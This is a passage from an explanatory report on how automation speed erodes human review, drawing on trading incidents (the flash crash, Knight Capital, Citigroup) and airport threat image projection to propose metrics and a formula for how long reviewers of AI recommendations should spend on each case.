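Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide, but this figure is rougher because they extrapolated it from one exchange in 2015.

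*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race to trade faster as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to pay for speed to avoid losing to the others, but when they all do, none gains an advantage. The same review notes that algorithmic trading also narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, so investors have benefited from automation but have also paid for the race.

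Traders keep competing on speed even as they all get faster. In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied price gaps between two products that track the S&P 500 share index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one barely changed. A trader benefits from speed only by being faster than other traders, unlike a stroke patient, who benefits from treatment ten minutes sooner whatever other hospitals do.

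### How speed removed a check

Traders who don't belong to an exchange reach it through a broker that does. The broker can check each order before passing it on, for example by comparing its size with what the client can afford. In the 2000s some brokers let clients bypass their systems and send orders straight to the exchange. WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010) explains that with "naked" access, nobody applied risk controls before an order arrived. Each check took a little time, which could let another trader's order arrive first. The research firm Aite Group estimated in 2009 that naked access accounted for 38 per cent of US stock trading.

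The broker was still legally responsible for these orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, proposed a rule against the practice in early 2010 and adopted it that November in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, requires brokers to apply financial controls before an order reaches the market. According to *Market Access*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA, the rule effectively prohibited naked access.

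The rule restored the check but not the human reviewer. Brokers now use software or specialised chips for it, and Markets Media reports that the chips add almost no delay. A chip can compare an order's value with a limit almost instantly, but this check doesn't cover the client's reason for selling, which a human reviewer could ask about. Markets Media also quotes an industry worry that competition over speed will push firms to make the controls as quick, "and therefore simple", as possible.

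### The flash crash and a five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered most of that second fall almost as quickly. The official findings, released that September and collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, traced the sequence. (The CFTC regulates US futures markets.)

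A mutual fund company had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. The company had earlier made a sale of the same size by combining manual trading with algorithms that also factored in price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

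At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange, CME, automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not complete any trades. The futures had just reached their lowest price of the day, and they rose when trading resumed. CME Group pointed out that the stock market, which had no equivalent pause, kept falling. CME had an interest in defending its system, and a single event can't prove that futures prices would have kept falling without the pause, but the timing and the contrast with the stock market make that plausible.

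In the stock market, many trading firms had systems that stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Each firm had good reason to stop, but their combined withdrawal removed many of the buyers. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. When firms that normally buy pause on their own, they can make a fall worse because others can keep selling, which a pause by the exchange would prevent.

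The following month the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual stocks. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), they halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. Regulators later replaced them with a system that also prevents trades outside a moving price band. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the futures pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news. People have little chance to find out what has happened in five seconds, which is plenty of time for algorithms to send new orders.

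### Knight Capital: 97 emails and 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital began using new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders activated the old function. It should have stopped once each customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the filled shares and never retested the rest.

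From 8:01 a.m. until trading opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened, the faulty server sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes, which led to 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

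Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up as the market opened. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated combined positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While Knight was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

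Knight had set a $2 million position limit on that account but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. By the end, the unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion. If they had built up evenly, the account would have exceeded its limit in less than a second. Blocking orders at $2 million would have left Knight with about one three-thousandth of the position, and a proportional loss would have been about $140,000.

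The SEC concluded that a second technician could also have prevented the incident by checking the servers before trading began. Such a check happens once per software release, so it wouldn't slow down any trade.

The Market Access Rule had already applied to Knight for a year, and Knight had decided that its controls complied. It had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one trading group, but not for the system that failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. The *Market Access Rule* section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report still lists inadequate pre-trade limits among its examiners' findings.

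### Citigroup: 711 warnings about one mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. This created an order for $444 billion of shares, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

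The trader checked the total, but the field used for the check displayed an incorrect value. A price feed was unavailable, so the software multiplied 58 million by −1 and showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. Most concerned soft blocks, which a trader can override, but some concerned hard blocks, which cancel an order and can't be overridden. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list. Reading it at two seconds a line would have taken about 24 minutes, but the trader dealt with this pop-up and the next in under a minute. One clear warning about the total might have worked better, but the warning meant for that purpose showed only that the total could not be found because market data were missing.

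The next pop-up did give a total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The table follows the order through Citigroup's systems.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept | $7 billion |
| Other automatic controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

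Citigroup's automatic controls blocked part of the order, preventing a far larger sale, and the algorithm was set to spread the rest over the day. This gave the trader time to notice a strange figure on a risk screen and cancel the order after 14 minutes. By then the bank had sold about 24 times as much as intended, and several European indices had fallen sharply for a short time. The bank lost $48 million.

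The people responsible for monitoring did not stop the order. The usual desk's staff were on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for them received 284 alerts within six seconds but escalated none. Its staff were phoning other trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

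The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million, and the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

### What now takes the place of review

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires several layers of protection. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. Exchanges add their own circuit breakers.

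| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Firms try out algorithms in a separate environment, and a designated person authorises their use |
| Pre-set limits | Software blocks orders whose price, value or size is outside set bounds |
| Execution throttle | Software disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades, until a designated person re-enables it |
| Kill switch | The firm can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders |
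| Circuit breaker | The exchange pauses trading after a large price move |
| Real-time monitoring | Traders and independent risk staff watch for disorderly trading |

People still make important decisions, but mostly before trading starts or after something unusual happens. They choose the limits, approve the software and decide whether to restart it. A firm may override a limit to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, and only after risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. Staff can therefore spend several minutes on an unusual order without delaying the thousands of ordinary ones.

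A limit protects the firm only while it is set at a useful level. In March 2020 Citigroup loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far, raising the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the May 2022 incident. The old setting would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

The regulation also requires firms to test every year whether their systems can handle twice the highest trading and message volumes of the previous six months. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, warns that a series of small updates can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

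ESMA's briefing followed a review prompted by the May 2022 crash. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA also says the rules still apply when a trader has to authorise an order, because trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm sets the order's price, timing or size.

### Five seconds to raise an alert

The European Commission's regulation sets a speed target for oversight by requiring real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Firms must then take remedial action "as soon as possible", with no fixed limit. Exchanges face the same five-second requirement, according to the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*.

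A deadline for alerts makes sense because staff can't respond to a problem they don't know about. But like time to notification for software that flags urgent scans, it doesn't cover how long staff take to respond. Citigroup's alerts appeared almost immediately, so its oversight would have counted as a success if judged by alert speed alone, even though the order continued for nearly 14 minutes.

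The target could also add to alert fatigue by encouraging firms to send more alerts than staff can use, since sending an alert is quicker than working out whether it matters. Even a prompt response can come too late to prevent a loss. At the rate Knight was trading, it would have made more than 7,000 trades in the first five seconds. Firms therefore need an automatic limit to stop the orders, as well as an alert so that someone can find the cause.

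### Making speed worth less

Exchanges use speed bumps and batch auctions to reduce the reward for being first. Speed bumps briefly delay some or all orders. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a coil of fibre-optic cable. IEX can update the prices of certain standing orders without this delay, so they are no longer stale when a fast trader's order arrives. Delaying every message equally wouldn't change who wins a race.

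Other exchanges delay only traders who want to accept an existing offer, so those who made the offers have time to cancel them. Critics object that this makes displayed prices less dependable. When the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced such a delay in 2015, Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that trading costs rose across the wider market. Fast firms could see a large order reach other exchanges and cancel their offers on Alpha before the rest of the order arrived there. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar proposal from the US exchange Cboe EDGA, saying the exchange had not shown that the delay would treat traders fairly.

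Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions instead. An exchange would collect orders for, say, 100 milliseconds and then match them all at a single price. If several traders wanted the same stale offer, the one willing to pay most would get it, so competition would push the price towards the share's new value. A trader who was 100 microseconds faster than the others would benefit only if news arrived in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, which is one thousandth of the interval.

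A 2020 laboratory experiment by Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas supports batch auctions. Participants could pay for faster communication with a simulated exchange, and they spent less on speed and had lower trading costs under batch auctions than under continuous trading. But real exchanges compete, and prices can change elsewhere while one exchange waits for its next auction. Traders who need to buy one share and sell another at the same moment may also dislike waiting. Exchanges also have a financial reason to resist batch auctions, because they sell fast connections and data. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in batches for decades, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

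Hospitals can't use this approach in stroke care, because the patient's condition makes speed valuable. It could apply where the pressure to be faster comes from a ranking. A hospital that meets a safe treatment time would then gain nothing by being a minute faster than its neighbour.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Trading firms can do without human review of each order partly because they can measure most losses in money, so they can cap the amount at risk and hold capital to cover it. Capital can't make up for the deaths that a wrong military strike or medical treatment can cause.

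Exchanges can also undo some trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from those before the fall, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six of 154 stocks. Even this partial protection is missing when a missile has hit its target or a drug has caused bleeding in the brain, since no one can cancel the strike and withdrawing the drug does not reverse the bleeding.

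Pre-set limits work best against errors that look abnormal. Citigroup's controls could stop a $444 billion order because it was far too large. If the trader had sold $58 million of the wrong shares, the order could have passed every limit. Many serious errors in hospitals and military targeting also look normal. Software can block ten times the normal dose of an antibiotic, but it can't tell from a normal dose that the patient has heart failure instead of pneumonia. The school in Minab appeared in the target database as an ordinary military building.

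A limit can still help if it applies to the evidence behind a decision. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated Iranian target records, which worked like Citigroup's soft blocks. If the military turned these warnings into hard blocks, someone outside the unit planning the strike could decide whether to lift one, much as a trading firm's risk staff verify a blocked order.

A wrongly blocked order in trading usually means a missed profit. Wrongly blocking an interceptor or a clot-dissolving drug could lead to a death, so those uses would need either looser limits or someone available to lift a block within seconds or minutes.

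## Measures that show whether review still catches errors

A trading firm's mistakes soon appear as losses in its accounts, but a hospital may never find out that it sent a patient home with a clot in the lung. Hospitals and armed forces therefore have to look for the errors their reviewers let through, and the table lists ways to do this. Each is a complementary metric, which an organisation reports alongside speed so that a gain in speed can't hide a loss of quality.

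| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on seeded errors | Seeded errors caught ÷ seeded errors shown | Known mistakes placed among real cases |
| Wrong acceptance rate | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations | Cases with a known right answer |
| Wrong override rate | Right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations | Cases with a known right answer |
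| Rushed high-stakes reviews | High-stakes reviews under a set time ÷ all high-stakes reviews | Start and end of each review; stakes rated in advance |
| Errors found on re-review | Wrong acceptances found ÷ acceptances re-reviewed | A random sample and a second reviewer |
| Outdated evidence | Decisions using evidence past a set age ÷ all decisions | The date someone last verified each key fact |
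| Independent checks | Decisions checked against a separate source ÷ all decisions | The origin of each piece of evidence |
| Time to discover and to correct | Discovery date − decision date; correction date − discovery date | A dated record of each known error |
| Harm per decision | Total harm ÷ number of decisions | Follow-up of what happened afterwards |

### Three designs, ranked by speed

Suppose an organisation tests three designs of the same decision-support system, each with 200 seeded errors. Design A shows reviewers the full evidence. Design B shows a short summary and an "accept" button. Design C shows the same summary as B but locks the button for the first 72 seconds.

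| Design | Median review | Errors caught | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 seconds | 126 of 200 | 63% | 56% to 70% |
| B | 20 seconds | 51 of 200 | 25.5% | 19% to 32% |
| C | 72 seconds | 50 of 200 | 25% | 19% to 31% |

The intervals come from a standard formula, where *p* is the detection rate and *n* the number of seeded errors:

interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

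A catches 37.5 percentage points more of the errors than B, but a report on speed alone would rank B first. The interval for the difference in errors caught runs from 28 to 47 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Reporting review time alone would be no better, because A and C both take 72 seconds. People using C spend most of that time waiting for the button to unlock, and they catch no more errors than people using B. A manager who had heard that short reviews are dangerous might well choose C.

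The formula assumes that the 200 results are independent. If only five reviewers handled them, one careless person could affect 40 results, and the uncertainty would be greater than the formula gives.

### How software teams pair speed with failures

Software teams have reported speed and failures together for years, using measures from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud. Three of its five metrics measure what DORA calls "throughput": how long a code change takes to reach users, how often a team releases changes, and how long it takes to recover from a failed release. The other two measure instability. The change fail rate is the share of releases that need immediate repair, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned and follow an incident. In an example from CD Foundation (2025), a team with three unplanned releases out of ten has a rework rate of 30 per cent.

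In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey advises teams to choose several measures, "including some with a healthy amount of tension between them", and warns that turning one into a goal encourages gaming. He also reports that speed and stability usually go together, and that the best teams do well on all five metrics. Making each change smaller can improve both, because smaller changes are easier to understand and reverse, so teams can deliver faster without checking less carefully.

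AI has made it more useful to track throughput and instability together. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, found that people who used AI more reported both higher throughput and higher instability. A year earlier, more AI use was associated with higher instability and slightly lower throughput. A team that tracked only speed would have seen throughput recover and missed the instability. DORA also tested the argument that instability matters less when teams can fix things quickly, and found no sign that AI use reduced the harm from instability. The results are self-reported and can't prove that AI caused either change.

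DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) gives an example of what instability could cost. A company makes 50 releases a year, of which 5 per cent fail. After adopting AI, it makes 56, of which 6 per cent fail. Each failure takes four hours to repair and costs $100,000 an hour.

| | Releases | Failures | Cost of downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 2.5 | $1,000,000 |
| After AI | 56 | 3.36 | $1,344,000 |

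The 12 per cent rise in releases and the 34 per cent rise in the cost of downtime are assumptions, not measurements. The model that uses them also includes large gains from the time developers save.

Faros, which has a commercial interest in the subject, reports measured data from 22,000 developers over two years. They completed about a third more tasks, while incidents per code change more than tripled. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its quality controls. Harvey told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second".

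A wrong diagnosis or a wrong target can go unnoticed for months, whereas people usually notice a failed software release quickly because a page stops loading or customers complain. To measure its failures, an organisation that makes such decisions needs some cases whose right answer it already knows.

### Fictional bombs at the airport

Airports create such cases with Threat Image Projection (TIP), the longest-running large-scale use of seeded errors. Screeners, who inspect X-ray images of baggage, hardly ever see a real bomb, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. TIP software adds a prerecorded X-ray of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 per cent of bags.

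A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the software removes it and the screener must inspect the bag again. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. The system records each fictional item as a hit or a miss, and the share of hits is the screener's hit rate, or detection rate. EU rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a set level, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

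Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether these scores are meaningful. They analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first split each screener's results randomly into two halves and correlated the scores. This correlation gives the reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck, such as getting an easy set of images.

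Reliability rises with the number of images, following the Spearman–Brown formula:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is how many times longer the test becomes. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, so 200 would give 2 × 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82. Buser and colleagues cite guidance that a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but that a score that affects someone's job should have a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images in a half-year. Screeners saw an average of 345, but many worked part-time or on other machines and saw far fewer.

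The researchers then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 per cent of these items. Those whose hit rate on the fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had roughly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item in a covert test, so the scores reflect skill at finding real objects. But hit rates were higher on the fictional threats than in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90 per cent of fictional threats will probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

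### When staff learn to spot the test

Some fictional threats look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their airport. They judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 per cent of the images in which the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, and 8 per cent of those in which it had added the threat to a bag.

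If screeners learn to look for flaws, they may score well and still miss real weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured how much the flaws help. They showed the same 600 images, with and without the threats, to 83 other screeners. A threat lying at an odd angle to everything around it was easier to find, while one that seemed to pass through another object was not clearly easier. They estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7. The airport could reduce this small difference by adding threats only to moderately full bags.

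Screeners' familiarity with the images may be a bigger problem. Over the four years Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate climbed past 90 per cent. Either the screeners had improved or they had begun to recognise the images, and the data couldn't show which. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images each year, so some could have stayed in use for a long time. High scores also made it harder to tell screeners apart. In the last half-year, each screener would have needed to see 728 images for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.9, and none had seen that many. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

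Seeded errors can also falsely reassure reviewers while they work. A screener who presses the button and learns that the image contained no fictional threat may assume the bag is safe. This is one reason Buser and colleagues say airports still need covert tests.

### Seeding errors in decision support

A fictional drug order could reach a pharmacy, unlike a fictional bomb that exists only on a screen. Software therefore has to intercept any approval of a seeded recommendation before someone acts on it, then tell the reviewer immediately. The organisation also needs a way to withdraw every seed in an emergency. If seeds make up 2 per cent of cases, reviewers have about 2 per cent more work. At that rate, a team that makes 1,000 decisions an hour would complete a 200-error test in about ten hours. A team that makes 50 a day would need 200 days, so it would do better to test in exercises.

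The detection rate measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors planted in the test. If every planted error is a contradiction visible on the screen, a high rate doesn't measure whether reviewers would catch errors like the outdated database entry for the Minab school. To test for that kind, the organisation could show reviewers an old record, leave a newer image available elsewhere, and count how many reviewers look for it.

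Managers can raise the score by planting easy errors, as can reviewers by warning one another. A separate team should write the planted errors, base them on past mistakes and keep them secret. Recording when misses occur is also useful. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on security, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then fell faster. A hospital or military unit that found the same pattern could shorten its reviewers' shifts at the screen.

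### Wrong acceptances and wrong overrides

A reviewer who rejects every AI recommendation has a detection rate of 100 per cent but also overrides every correct recommendation. If the AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything unread scores well on overall accuracy. An organisation has to report wrong acceptances and wrong overrides separately to see either problem.

TIP usually covers only the first. The system in Buser and colleagues' study couldn't provide a usable count of false alarms, because screeners also stopped bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) included a plan to count false alarms in an early US test of the method.

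With both rates, an organisation can use signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to notice a problem from their willingness to report one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes it for testing how well people check AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

*H* is the detection rate and *F* is the wrong override rate. The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a reviewer tells wrong recommendations from right ones, and is 0 for a reviewer who guesses. The criterion, *c*, is higher for reviewers who are more reluctant to reject recommendations. The figures below are invented.

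| | Detection rate | Wrong override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 63% | 5% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Reviewer 2 | 63% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Reviewer 3 | 26% | 0.4% | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Reviewer 2 catches as many errors as Reviewer 1 but rejects eight times as many correct recommendations. Reviewer 2 probably needs better information or training. Reviewer 3 can tell correct recommendations from wrong ones as well as Reviewer 1 can, but accepts almost everything. A clearer screen might not change that, so a manager should first find out whether Reviewer 3 is under pressure to approve.

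The same framework gives the best threshold for rejecting a recommendation:

threshold = (right recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations) × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a wrong acceptance)

The reviewer should reject a recommendation when the evidence is more than this many times as likely to appear if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the first ratio is 980 to 20, or 49. The next table shows what a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should do in that case.

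| A wrong acceptance costs | Threshold | Best detection rate | Wrong override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as a wrong override | 49 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 100 times as much | 0.49 | 91% | 26% |

A detection rate of 63 per cent would be too low for approving strikes but higher than spelling suggestions require. This is why *Measuring the Human Contribution* describes over-reliance as using a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes.

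Small tests need a correction because a reviewer who catches five errors out of five has a rate of 100 per cent, for which *z* is infinite. Adding 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number shown gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the person and the machine separate d′ values and uses them to predict how much responsibility the person really has for the result. An organisation could measure both values by testing reviewers without the AI and the AI without reviewers. If the AI alone does far better, human approval may add very little. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and notes that people can miss a warning sign because the interface is poor or the sign appears too briefly. It separates monitoring from intervention, and d′ doesn't measure intervention. A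 reviewer may spot every error but lack the authority to stop anything, so an organisation should also check how often a rejection prevented the action.

Some measures proposed as error rates do not measure errors. The website SpreadsheetPoint sensibly suggests that military targeting cells publish errors alongside speed, but it defines the false positive rate as the share of AI-flagged candidates that people later reject, which is an override rate. If reviewers stopped rejecting candidates, this rate would fall to zero and the AI would appear to make no false positives.

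### Looking again at accepted recommendations

Seeded errors show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. To find others, an organisation can draw a random sample of accepted recommendations and have a second person decide each case again. This person shouldn't see the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, since either could influence their judgment. Mixing in some rejected cases makes the earlier decision harder to guess and reveals wrong overrides.

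Suppose reviewers accept 9,700 of 10,000 recommendations and reject 300. The organisation re-reviews a tenth of the acceptances and all of the rejections.

| | Total | Re-reviewed | Recommendation was wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,700 | 970 | 10 | 100 |
| Rejected | 300 | 300 | 160 | 160 |

Reviewers caught an estimated 160 of 260 wrong recommendations, a detection rate of 62 per cent. They also rejected 140 correct recommendations, or 1.4 per cent of all correct ones. The detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 77 per cent, because it depends on only ten errors in the sample. At five minutes a case, the exercise takes about 106 hours.

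Finding no errors in a small sample proves little. If second reviewers check 300 acceptances and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean up to 97 errors among these 9,700 acceptances. Second reviewers can also make mistakes, so a third person should settle disagreements. Like extra approvers of a military target, second reviewers need newer or separate evidence, or they will miss the same hidden errors and make the first review look better than it was. Software should draw the sample, because a manager who picks the cases can leave out the awkward ones.

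### Review times and the evidence behind a decision

To find out whether difficult cases get more attention, an organisation has to rate the stakes of each case before review begins, then report review times for each level. Very short times are the most informative. If a file takes at least 30 seconds to read, a reviewer who finished a high-stakes case in five seconds can't have read it. Long times prove much less, as dwell times on hospital alerts and design C both show. Comparing review times with queue length also helps, because if reviews of similar cases get shorter whenever the queue grows, the workload is affecting how long reviewers spend on each case.

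Staff can defeat the measure by leaving a case open while they do something else, or by rating more cases as low-stakes, so a sudden fall in the number of high-stakes cases is worth investigating.

The age of evidence should be measured from when someone last verified it, because a database may show yesterday's date on an entry that nobody has checked for years. The acceptable age depends on the fact. A vehicle's position may be out of date in minutes, while a building's use may stay the same for months. Reporting the age of the oldest fact on which a decision depends is better than reporting an average, because one old fact can invalidate the decision even if the other ten are new.

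Measuring independence requires tracing each piece of evidence to its origin. Three reports copied from one database entry count as one source. Staff under pressure may "verify" an entry by clicking a button that renews its date, so the record should show what they compared it with. Measures of independence and recency show where an error could pass through review even if every reviewer is careful. They don't show that the evidence is correct, since a new image can be misleading and two separate sources can both be wrong.

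### After the decision

Delays in discovering errors and delays in correcting them need different remedies. If an organisation discovers errors slowly, it needs to follow up its decisions better. If it corrects them slowly after discovering them, somebody knows about the problem and can't or won't fix it, as with the Minab entry that an analyst had questioned in 2019.

Both times are easy to misread because they cover only known errors. Suppose a hospital has corrected four errors in two days each, while six more have been open for two months. Its average time to correct is two days if it counts only the corrected errors, so it should also report how many are still open and for how long. An organisation that never looks for errors will have few to report, so these times mean little without the number of decisions it has re-reviewed. A better search can also make the figures look worse at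 first because it finds old mistakes.

Harm per decision is the measure closest to what people care about. It should include harm from wrong acceptances, wrong overrides and delay, because leaving out delay would make a slow process look safer than it is. Reports should also show total harm, which can grow with the number of decisions, as it did with US strikes in Somalia.

The number of decisions is the easiest part of a harm rate to manipulate. Suppose a unit makes 1,000 decisions and ten cause serious harm, a rate of 1 per cent. If it starts counting 1,000 routine dismissals it previously excluded, the rate halves although just as many people are hurt. Serious harm is also rare enough for the rate to change by chance, so a department with four cases one year and two the next may not have improved. It will usually learn sooner whether its reviewers still catch mistakes by using seeded errors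 and re-review.

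## How to decide how long a review should last

An organisation that knows how many errors its reviewers catch still has to decide how long they should spend on each case. A longer review catches more errors, but it also delays every correct decision. If the organisation can estimate the harm from missed errors and from delay, it can calculate the review time that minimises the total.

### Balancing delay against missed errors

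Let *d* be the cost of each second of review, including the reviewer's pay and any harm from waiting. Let *p* be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, and *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches. If reviewers find errors as in the earlier search model, the expected cost of a decision is:

expected cost = d × t + p × L × (1 − q × (1 − exp(−t ÷ τ)))

The first part is the loss from delay and the second is the expected loss from missed errors. As before, *t* is the review time, *q* is the share of errors visible to the reviewer, and a larger τ means a slower search.

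Another second of review is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. After *t* seconds, the next second prevents harm worth about (q × p × L ÷ τ) × exp(−t ÷ τ). The reviewer should stop when this has fallen to *d*, which gives:

best time = τ × ln(q × p × L ÷ (d × τ))

ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp. If the result is negative, the best review time is zero, because even the first second of review does more harm than good.

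Suppose τ is 60 seconds, *q* is 0.9, 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a missed error costs 10,000 and each second of delay costs 0.5. The best review time is then 60 × ln 6, or about 108 seconds.

| Review time | Cost of delay | Expected cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 seconds | 10 | 149 | 159 |
| 72 seconds | 36 | 74 | 110 |
| 108 seconds | 54 | 50 | 104 |
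| 5 minutes | 150 | 21 | 171 |

The total changes little near the best review time, so an organisation needs only rough values for *q* and τ, which it can estimate by testing reviewers with seeded errors at several review times. But the total rises substantially when the review time is far from the best one. It is about 50% above its minimum for a 20-second review, and higher still for a five-minute review.

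The best review time depends heavily on the loss from delay. If each second of delay adds a loss of 1 instead of 0.5, the best review takes 66 seconds, and if it adds 2, only 24. At 3 or more the best time is zero, and pre-set limits like those in financial markets have to provide the protection. The best time rises slowly with the stakes, so making a missed error ten times as harmful adds only 138 seconds.

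A clearer display can improve both speed and accuracy. If it halves τ to 30 seconds, the best review time falls from 108 seconds to 75, and the detection rate rises from 75 to about 82 per cent.

### What the formula leaves out

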